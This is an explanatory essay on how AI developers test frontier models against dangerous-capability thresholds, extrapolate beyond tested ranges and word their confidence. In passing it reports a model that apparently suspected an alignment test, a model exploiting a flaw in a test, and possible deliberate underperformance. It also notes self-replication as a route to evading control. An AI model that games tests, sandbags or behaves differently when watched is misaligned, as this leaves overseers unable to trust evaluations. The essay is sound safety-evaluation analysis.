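# Stating confidence about AI capability thresholds beyond what has been tested

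## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the people responsible for an AI system judge that it needs stronger safeguards or that work on it should stop. Most thresholds now in use come from the companies that build the most capable systems, which publish them in frontier safety policies. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers have since published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies have also begun to gain legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's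 SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act are also asked to produce one.

### Three thresholds

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been in effect since July 2026 and sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold applies to systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold applies to systems that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind.

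Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This version of the framework dates from April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but Help Net Security's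 *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October.

The example from automated AI research comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the one for automation when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future, perhaps before the next scheduled assessment.

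### Why the real task is seldom the test

Taken literally, the lower of Anthropic's biological thresholds would be tested by giving novices a model and having them try to make a weapon, which is too dangerous to do responsibly. For automated research, the obstacle is more often time. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has two alternative criteria. One is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and anyone who waits for it will learn that a model has crossed the threshold months after it happened.

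One of Anthropic's two criteria for automated research raises the same difficulty. The criterion is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to the automation of research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic will count such a doubling if it observes or expects one, so a forecast can be enough to meet the criterion.

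Developers also have to judge models they have not yet trained. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, which would let the company treat a model as safe somewhat beyond the point at which it was tested. In a review of its first year under the policy, kept in its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

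Laboratory studies and assessments by outside specialists require a lot of money and expert time, so OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and reserves those studies and assessments for what it calls deep dives.

Some thresholds are also hard to test because their definitions use baselines that no longer exist. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google measures uplift, the ability that a model adds to its user's own, against a baseline with no generative AI. Experimenters can keep AI tools away from a control group, but this only approximates the earlier conditions.

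### From a score to a verdict

Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which stand in for dangerous tasks that they cannot test. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, follow five stages in making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Answering well shows that a model has the knowledge, but it does not establish whether a novice using the model could do the lab work.

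For cyber attacks, one proxy is a cyber range, a simulated network where people or AI agents can practise attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' cyber thresholds and uses results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network as evidence of what current agents can do. In this example, four claims link the evidence to the verdict, each larger than the one above it.

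| Link | On the cyber range | How the evaluator arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the proxy | The agent completed a certain number of the 32 steps | Measurement |
| Ability on the proxy | With the best tools and a larger computing budget, the agent could complete a certain number | Measurement in part, judgement for the rest |
| Ability on the real task | The agent could, or could not, break into defended company networks | Judgement |
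| Position relative to the threshold | That ability does, or does not, amount to what the threshold describes | Judgement |

The score is a measurement, and another team with the same model, range and budget should get a similar result. A claim about the model's ability on the proxy goes beyond the score, because a model can fail when it lacks a better tool, clearer instructions or more attempts. Evaluators can narrow this gap with more testing, but they cannot try every tool, and some of the tools that an attacker will use do not exist yet.

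The step to the real task rests on resemblance. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public proxy available, but they do not treat it as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. One difference is that every agent on the range starts from the same fixed way into the network, which keeps results comparable. A real intruder has to get in first, by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues model a real attack as a sequence of phases, all of which must succeed:

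P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the probability that a phase succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have. The overall probability depends heavily on how well results on the range transfer to reality. In an invented example, a ten-phase attack would succeed about 35% of the time if each phase had a 90% chance, and about 11% of the time if each had an 80% chance. An evaluator who is slightly too optimistic or too pessimistic about every phase will therefore badly misjudge the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

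Evaluators who agree on what a model can do in the real world may still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, because terms such as "reasonably hardened" target are open to interpretation. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are matters of judgement, and the scores cover only what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber capability without triggering Google's threshold, because Google's depends on the additional harm expected from a model and OpenAI's on what the model can do. They add that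 companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A developer could shorten the chain by setting the threshold on the score itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed something close to this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. There would be little dispute about whether a model had crossed such a limit, but someone would still have to judge at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

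### Two meanings of elicitation

The literature uses the word "elicitation" for two activities that bear on different parts of this chain.

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test. To approximate what a determined misuser could extract, OpenAI runs the model at its highest settings, uses a version that almost never refuses a request, and supplies the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages). Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Tests can also omit existing techniques. In the review of its first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ones such as best-of-N, in which the tester draws several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the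 model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model's ability on the proxy to be low, but the scores alone could not establish this.

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from people, along with their uncertainty. Risk analysts in the nuclear power industry have long used it where data are scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Experts judge what a given benchmark result implies for quantities in a model of real attacks, such as the probability that one phase succeeds, and each gives a most likely value and an interval. Nobody has measured these quantities, and more work on the AI model in the test environment would not produce them. Expert estimates also cannot make up for a test in which the AI model performed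 below its ability.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A verdict that a model is below a threshold is a rule-out, and a verdict that it has reached the threshold is a rule-in. To rule a capability out, an evaluator needs a task easier than the real one, which any model able to do the real task would also pass. If the model fails despite thorough elicitation, it is below the threshold. If it passes, the evaluator has learned little, because many models that can't do the real task might also pass. To rule a capability in, the evaluator needs a task at least as demanding as the real one. A model that passes has reached the threshold, but one that fails may still be able to do the real task.

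OpenAI uses its automated tests mainly to rule out High or Critical capability. Before testing, the company sets "indicative thresholds", scores at which a model may have reached the capability. If the results stay below them, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise, the group can ask for a deep dive or decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The scores inform that decision, but OpenAI says it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

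In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Less than four weeks later, after more evidence and further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. Developers may also act without concluding that a model has met a threshold. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

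Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes a stronger model from a weaker one. Every new model then passes, which shows little because the task is easy. The evaluator has to build a harder proxy or use other evidence, such as trends in the length of tasks that models can complete or the opinions of people who work with the model.

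In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff. In its current policy, Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will establish whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for strong arguments instead.

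Any link in the argument that rests on judgement can be strong or weak, and a verdict of "below the threshold" alone does not show which links are weak. The evaluator has to judge how sure they are of those links and choose how to state that confidence, whether as a probability, an interval, a bound or a phrase such as "cannot rule out".

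## What it means to go beyond the tested range

The tested range is the set of tasks, difficulty levels, computing budgets, conditions and models on which evaluators have obtained results. An extrapolation is a claim about anything outside that range, inferred from results inside it. Almost every claim that a model has not reached a dangerous capability threshold includes an extrapolation, because the dangerous task itself usually lies outside the tested range.

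### Sampling error and extrapolation

Evaluators often publish a score with a standard error or an interval, which readers can easily mistake for the uncertainty of the whole verdict. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. The model should do about as well on other questions from the same set, and we can calculate how closely the results should agree. If the test had 200 questions, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%. With 800 questions, the interval would be half as wide.

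How well a model's score on a set of test questions predicts its performance against a company's network depends on how closely the questions resemble a real attack. Asking more questions of the same kind does not reduce this uncertainty. The same limit applies to published results. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) note that the standard errors in METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 model describe how much the score would vary with a different mix of similar tasks. Those standard errors do not cover how the score would change on dissimilar tasks.

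Evaluators go beyond the tested range mainly when they extend their conclusions to harder or longer tasks, larger budgets or better tools, real-world conditions, or later models.

### Harder and longer tasks

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The longest task in its suite takes 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI could not determine how sharply their reliability would fall on longer ones. As a result, the upper bounds of its intervals for these models are far above the estimates.

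To estimate a model's success rate on 48-hour tasks from its results on 12-hour tasks, an evaluator has to assume something about how failures arise. Suppose a model completes 95% of 12-hour tasks. If a 48-hour task resembles four of these in a row, each with an independent chance of failure, the model will succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The true rate will be lower if the model gradually loses track of its earlier work, and it may be higher if the model can notice and fix its mistakes. All of these assumptions fit the 12-hour results, and running more 12-hour tasks would not show which is right.

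### Larger budgets and better tools

A model may also fail a test because it ran out of computing budget. Evaluators usually count this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the budget makes. In the main experiment, six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The researchers added AISI's existing results from two cyber tests, which brought the number of models to 12. These tests were a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden string, and The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range from the earlier example.

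The budgets in the main experiment ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of a model's work grew too long, software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of these conditions.

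| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mainly the newer ones |
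| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 or 2 of 6, depending on feedback |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | all 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because published evaluations already allow millions of tokens on them. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's research summary *More compute, more capability*. The gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

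To decide whether a model was still improving, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score at the largest budget, B, and g is the rate of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens. Any g of at least one percentage point counted as continued improvement. A gain of 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling meets that threshold, so the last column of the table includes curves that were barely rising as well as steep ones.

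AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the 71 tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. The 8% amounts to about six tasks, and AISI acknowledges that it had too few samples to estimate success rates precisely.

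That share is small, but it matters for rule-outs because a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with 80% reliability, the best models can complete tasks of about 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours on 50 million. The 14-hour figure is itself an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks to its suite since it gave the maximum as 12 hours.

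Evaluators could try to extrapolate success rates to token budgets they cannot afford to test. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's hypothetical example is a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would score about 48% with 500 million tokens. The pattern must break down at some point because no score can exceed 100%, but results up to 50 million tokens would not show where.

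OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises that if a score is still improving as the budget grows, evaluators should present it as performance under that budget and harness (the scaffold and other software around the model), not as a ceiling. If the score is still rising after they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible, they should state clearly that it is only a lower bound. The playbook also recommends that they consider reporting the expected cost per success, because an attack that rarely works may still be a practical threat if the attacker can afford many attempts.

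A curve that has levelled off does not set an upper bound either, because better tools may raise it again. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 test. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

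A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Feedback during a test can also make the score hard to apply to real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for many cyber tasks, because an attacker can often check whether an exploit works, but a novice following a model's advice in a laboratory may have no quick way to check it.

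### Real conditions

A task can be harder or easier in the real world than in a test. Human defenders may notice an attack that would have succeeded on an undefended range, but a real network may also offer routes that the evaluators did not think of. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that one unforeseen route can undermine a rule-out, because a model might then fail the proxy task but still manage the dangerous one.

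Conditions also differ if a model can recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deceptive behaviour, in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its aims matched those of its developers. Apollo found no such signs in comparison samples without the threat. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it suspected such a test, so its behaviour without that suspicion still has to be inferred.

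### Later models and the precursor argument

Developers also need to anticipate what their next model will be able to do. Newer models are generally more capable, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Newer models also tend to benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A budget large enough to show what one model can do may therefore be too small for its successor.

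People usually reason about a model that does not exist yet by looking for a precursor, a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one. By this reasoning, if a current model lacks the precursor, developers can keep building for a while without creating the dangerous ability. AISI, for example, tests whether models can replicate themselves, which it regards as one of the prerequisites for evading human control. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

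Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine the premises behind this argument. The most basic is that the dangerous ability requires the simpler one. Sometimes this is plausible, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they object that researchers have no good method for establishing the order in which abilities arise. A model might learn the dangerous ability without first learning the simpler one, and its developers would not get the warning they expected.

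The argument also assumes that tests will detect the precursor once a model has it. As with any test of an existing model, the proxy may be a poor measure of the precursor, the evaluators may fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify this assumption more easily for misuse by people, where they only have to elicit the model's abilities better than the likely attackers would. A system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to elicit.

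There also has to be a wide gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict the size of this gap, or even whether it exists. Both abilities might depend on a third factor and arrive together. Better elicitation could bring out both at once, with no further training. Or a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task could pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

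Even a wide gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability doesn't help if developers test too rarely, because a model could acquire both between one evaluation and the next. If the risk is misuse, a developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing at that stage may be too late for a model that acts against its developers' intentions, because training it or using it internally could already be dangerous.

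The last premise is that developers track everything that contributes to progress. Otherwise, they cannot tell how far a new model has moved beyond the last one they tested. They need to track the model's architecture, data quality, training methods and algorithmic improvements, as well as training compute. Barnett and Thiergart consider this the easiest premise to satisfy, particularly if regulators require developers to report honestly. Developers would still have to predict what ability a given set of inputs will produce, and when Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024, evaluators had no track record of doing so accurately.

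These objections show that the premises lack support, not that they are false. In some areas precursors may well give ample warning. But the premises can also fail together. A new training method might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at once, through an input nobody was tracking.

### The safety buffer

Early scaling policies used the supposed gap to decide when to test again. If a model passed its evaluations, the developer would treat a certain amount of further scaling as safe and run new evaluations before reaching that limit. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies discussed this safety buffer explicitly. OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on it implicitly.

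How long a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If scale means the combined gain from computing power and algorithms, and that gain is ninefold a year as in the earlier example, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would last about ten months. At the doubled rate of progress, it would last about five, so evaluators would have to test twice as often when they might also need to build harder tests.

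The current policies put more weight on other methods. Google's alert thresholds are based on measured abilities rather than a fixed multiple of scale. Anthropic now relies on the strong arguments it asks developers to make and, for automated research, also on forecasts of progress. An alert threshold removes the need to convert scale into ability, but the gap between it and the critical level must still be wide enough for evaluators to test the model before it reaches that level.

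### The chance of missing a crossing

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a testing programme can fail to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale, on which the system's true level is yₜ and the threshold is y*. A function r(y) gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level. The system always fails tests of levels above its own, and the evaluators' estimate of its ability is the highest level that any test detects. If the system has passed the threshold, the probability that no test reveals this is

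P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to yₜ.

Only tests of levels between the threshold and the system's true level affect the chance of missing the crossing. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the chance that the tests have still missed the crossing when the system reaches level 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the evaluators have no resources for harder tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the integral of sensitivity from level 5 to level 10 falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. A sensitivity of 2 below level 6 would keep that chance to about 9%, because the tests just above the threshold would probably catch the crossing. If the threshold is well above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% with either sensitivity below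 level 6.

In these simulations, evaluators increasingly underestimate systems' abilities as the systems outgrow the tests. Evaluators may also detect a crossing late, or never, if most of their tests lie below the threshold. Precursor tests lie there by design, so a programme that relies on them has few other ways to detect a crossing if they give no warning. Evaluators who test only above the threshold, however, cannot tell when a system is approaching it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests of more severe dangers.

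In the model, a test that misses an ability in one system will also miss it in the next unless evaluators change the test, so running the same tests more often would not reduce the eventual chance of a miss. Commercial competition can make matters worse by reducing investment in new tests. Bova and colleagues simulate a case in which early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a time, but the estimates then fall sharply behind just after the system passes the threshold. The good early results could leave people more confident than they should be.

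The model favours the precursor argument by putting every danger on one scale, which assumes that abilities arrive in order of severity. That assumption is close to the premise that Barnett and Thiergart find hardest to justify. The model also leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo but found it too difficult to infer how sensitive those tests were, so the percentages do not describe any real testing programme.

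## What a statement of confidence can mean

A developer that has finished its tests might announce, "We are 90% confident that the model is below the threshold." Readers could take the 90% as a probability, as the confidence level of an interval, as a success rate for the tests, or as a way of saying that the evidence is good. Each reading needs different evidence, so a developer may be able to support one but not another.

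### Four readings of one sentence

Most people would take the sentence to report a credence, which is a person's probability for a claim, given what that person knows. A credence of 90% that the model is below the threshold implies a credence of 10% that it has crossed it. Bets are one way to measure a credence. Someone with a credence of 90% would consider £90 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the model is below the threshold and nothing otherwise. Two evaluators who have seen different results can hold different credences about the same model without either being mistaken.

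The 90% may instead belong to an interval for a quantity. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 12 hours, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The evaluators' 90% interval for the model's time horizon runs from 4 to 11 hours. If this is a confidence interval in the statistician's sense, the 90% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over many repetitions of the study. A credible interval contains the value with 90% probability, given the data and what the evaluators assumed beforehand. Even with a credible interval, the credence that the model is below the threshold is a different number from the 90%. If the interval leaves 5% on each side, the chance of a value above 11 hours is 5%, so the credence that the model is below 12 hours should be at least 95%, provided the tested tasks are a fair guide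 to the others.

A developer that states 90% confidence might also mean that the same test procedure, applied to many models that had crossed the threshold, would reveal the capability in 90% of them. This frequency is the evaluation's sensitivity, and it doesn't by itself give the probability that a particular model has crossed the threshold. That probability also depends on how likely a crossing seemed before testing. If the same tests find nothing, a developer that had expected a crossing should still think it more likely than a developer that had thought it far-fetched.

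Finally, "90% confident" can describe the weight of evidence, which is how much evidence a credence rests on, and so how far new evidence would move it. The speaker may mean only that the team tested the model thoroughly and does not expect to change its mind. Weight has no natural percentage scale, so on this reading "90% confident" just means "very confident".

### Equal credences on unequal evidence

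Two evaluators can hold the same credence on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose each believes that a model's next attempt at a hacking task has a 5% chance of success. Neither knows the model's true success rate, so each spreads their uncertainty over the possible rates with a beta distribution, a curve defined by two numbers, a and b:

mean of Beta(a, b) = a / (a + b)

Each success the evaluator observes adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. An evaluator who starts with Beta(1, 1), under which all success rates are equally probable, and then observes 18 failures ends up with Beta(1, 19). One who starts the same way and observes 49 successes and 949 failures ends up with Beta(50, 950).

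| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts observed | 18 | 998 |
| Chance that the next attempt succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Range that holds the true rate with 95% probability | 0.1% to 17.6% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| Chance for the next attempt after one more success | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Chance for the next attempt after 20 more failures | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance of at least one success in the next 20 attempts | 51% | 64% |

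One success almost doubles the first evaluator's estimate but barely changes the second's, so the first has good reason to run more tests and the second has little to gain from them.

The last row matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. The evaluators give the same probability of success for one attempt but different probabilities for twenty. The first evaluator thinks the model may almost never succeed, in which case all twenty attempts would probably fail. If a developer publishes only the 5%, readers cannot work out either evaluator's figure for twenty attempts.

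The second evaluator has a lot of evidence, but only about the hacking task. More attempts at that task would not show how it compares with attacking a defended company.

### Scales that keep likelihood and confidence apart

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long had to give governments judgements of this kind, and both have written rules that separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these grades to judge their confidence in a finding, on five levels from very low to very high. Likelihood has a separate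 scale of words, each standing for a range of probabilities. The guidance tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and distinguishes it from "statistical confidence".

If scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should describe only the evidence and the degree of agreement. If scientists know the direction or order of magnitude of a change, authors can add a confidence level where possible. Authors should give a probability for an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. They must use "about as likely as not" only for probabilities of 33% to 66%, not to express a lack of knowledge.

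Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. An AI evaluator might write, for example, that a model could not break into a company network if real networks resemble the test range (high confidence), and that real networks do resemble it (low confidence). A single grade for the whole verdict would not show that the doubt is mainly about the resemblance.

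In the United States, the need for clearer rules became apparent after searches in Iraq found no weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainty, and the directive ICD 203 put this requirement into practice in 2007.

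The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It uses "likelihood" for the chance of an event or development, and "confidence" for the strength of the basis for a judgement, including its logic, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An AI evaluator who followed this rule might write: "The model is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests mainly on staff opinion." Under the IPCC's rules, the same evaluator would have to leave out the likelihood, because those rules allow one only when confidence is high.

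The American rule suits capability thresholds better. Developers have to decide about safeguards even when their evidence is poor, and if probabilities were allowed only on good evidence, there would be none in the cases where people disagree most. The drawback of the American rule is that readers may remember "very unlikely" and forget the sentence after it.

The separation is also hard to maintain in practice. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

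### How readers take "unlikely"

The two bodies also give different meanings to the same words.

| Wording | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

An estimated 40% chance of a crossing is "unlikely" under ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 and "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares further scales, on which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO.

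Few readers know any of these tables. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people, mostly members of the Australian public, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. The researchers scored each participant's range against the official one by dividing the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered. For instance, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% would score 10/19, or about 53%, against the official 5–20%.

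Participants who saw only the words scored 32% on average. The average rose to 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, but only to 39% with a link to the full table, partly because fewer than half of that group clicked on it. Participants were least consistent about "unlikely". Their best estimates averaged 22% for the word on its own and 29% for the word in a sentence, where the standard deviation was about 21 percentage points.

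Readers also tend to interpret extreme probability terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. Budescu and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the IPCC's terms on laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports from Budescu's research that the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. A developer that describes crossing a threshold as "very unlikely" could therefore alarm some readers far more than it intends.

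Professional training does not remove the problem. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. The lowest estimate was 8 avalanches on 100 slopes. The forecasters may have chosen low numbers because a 10% chance of an avalanche is high compared with the chance on an ordinary day. AI evaluators may similarly call crossing a threshold "likely" when they only mean that it is much more probable than it was for the previous model.

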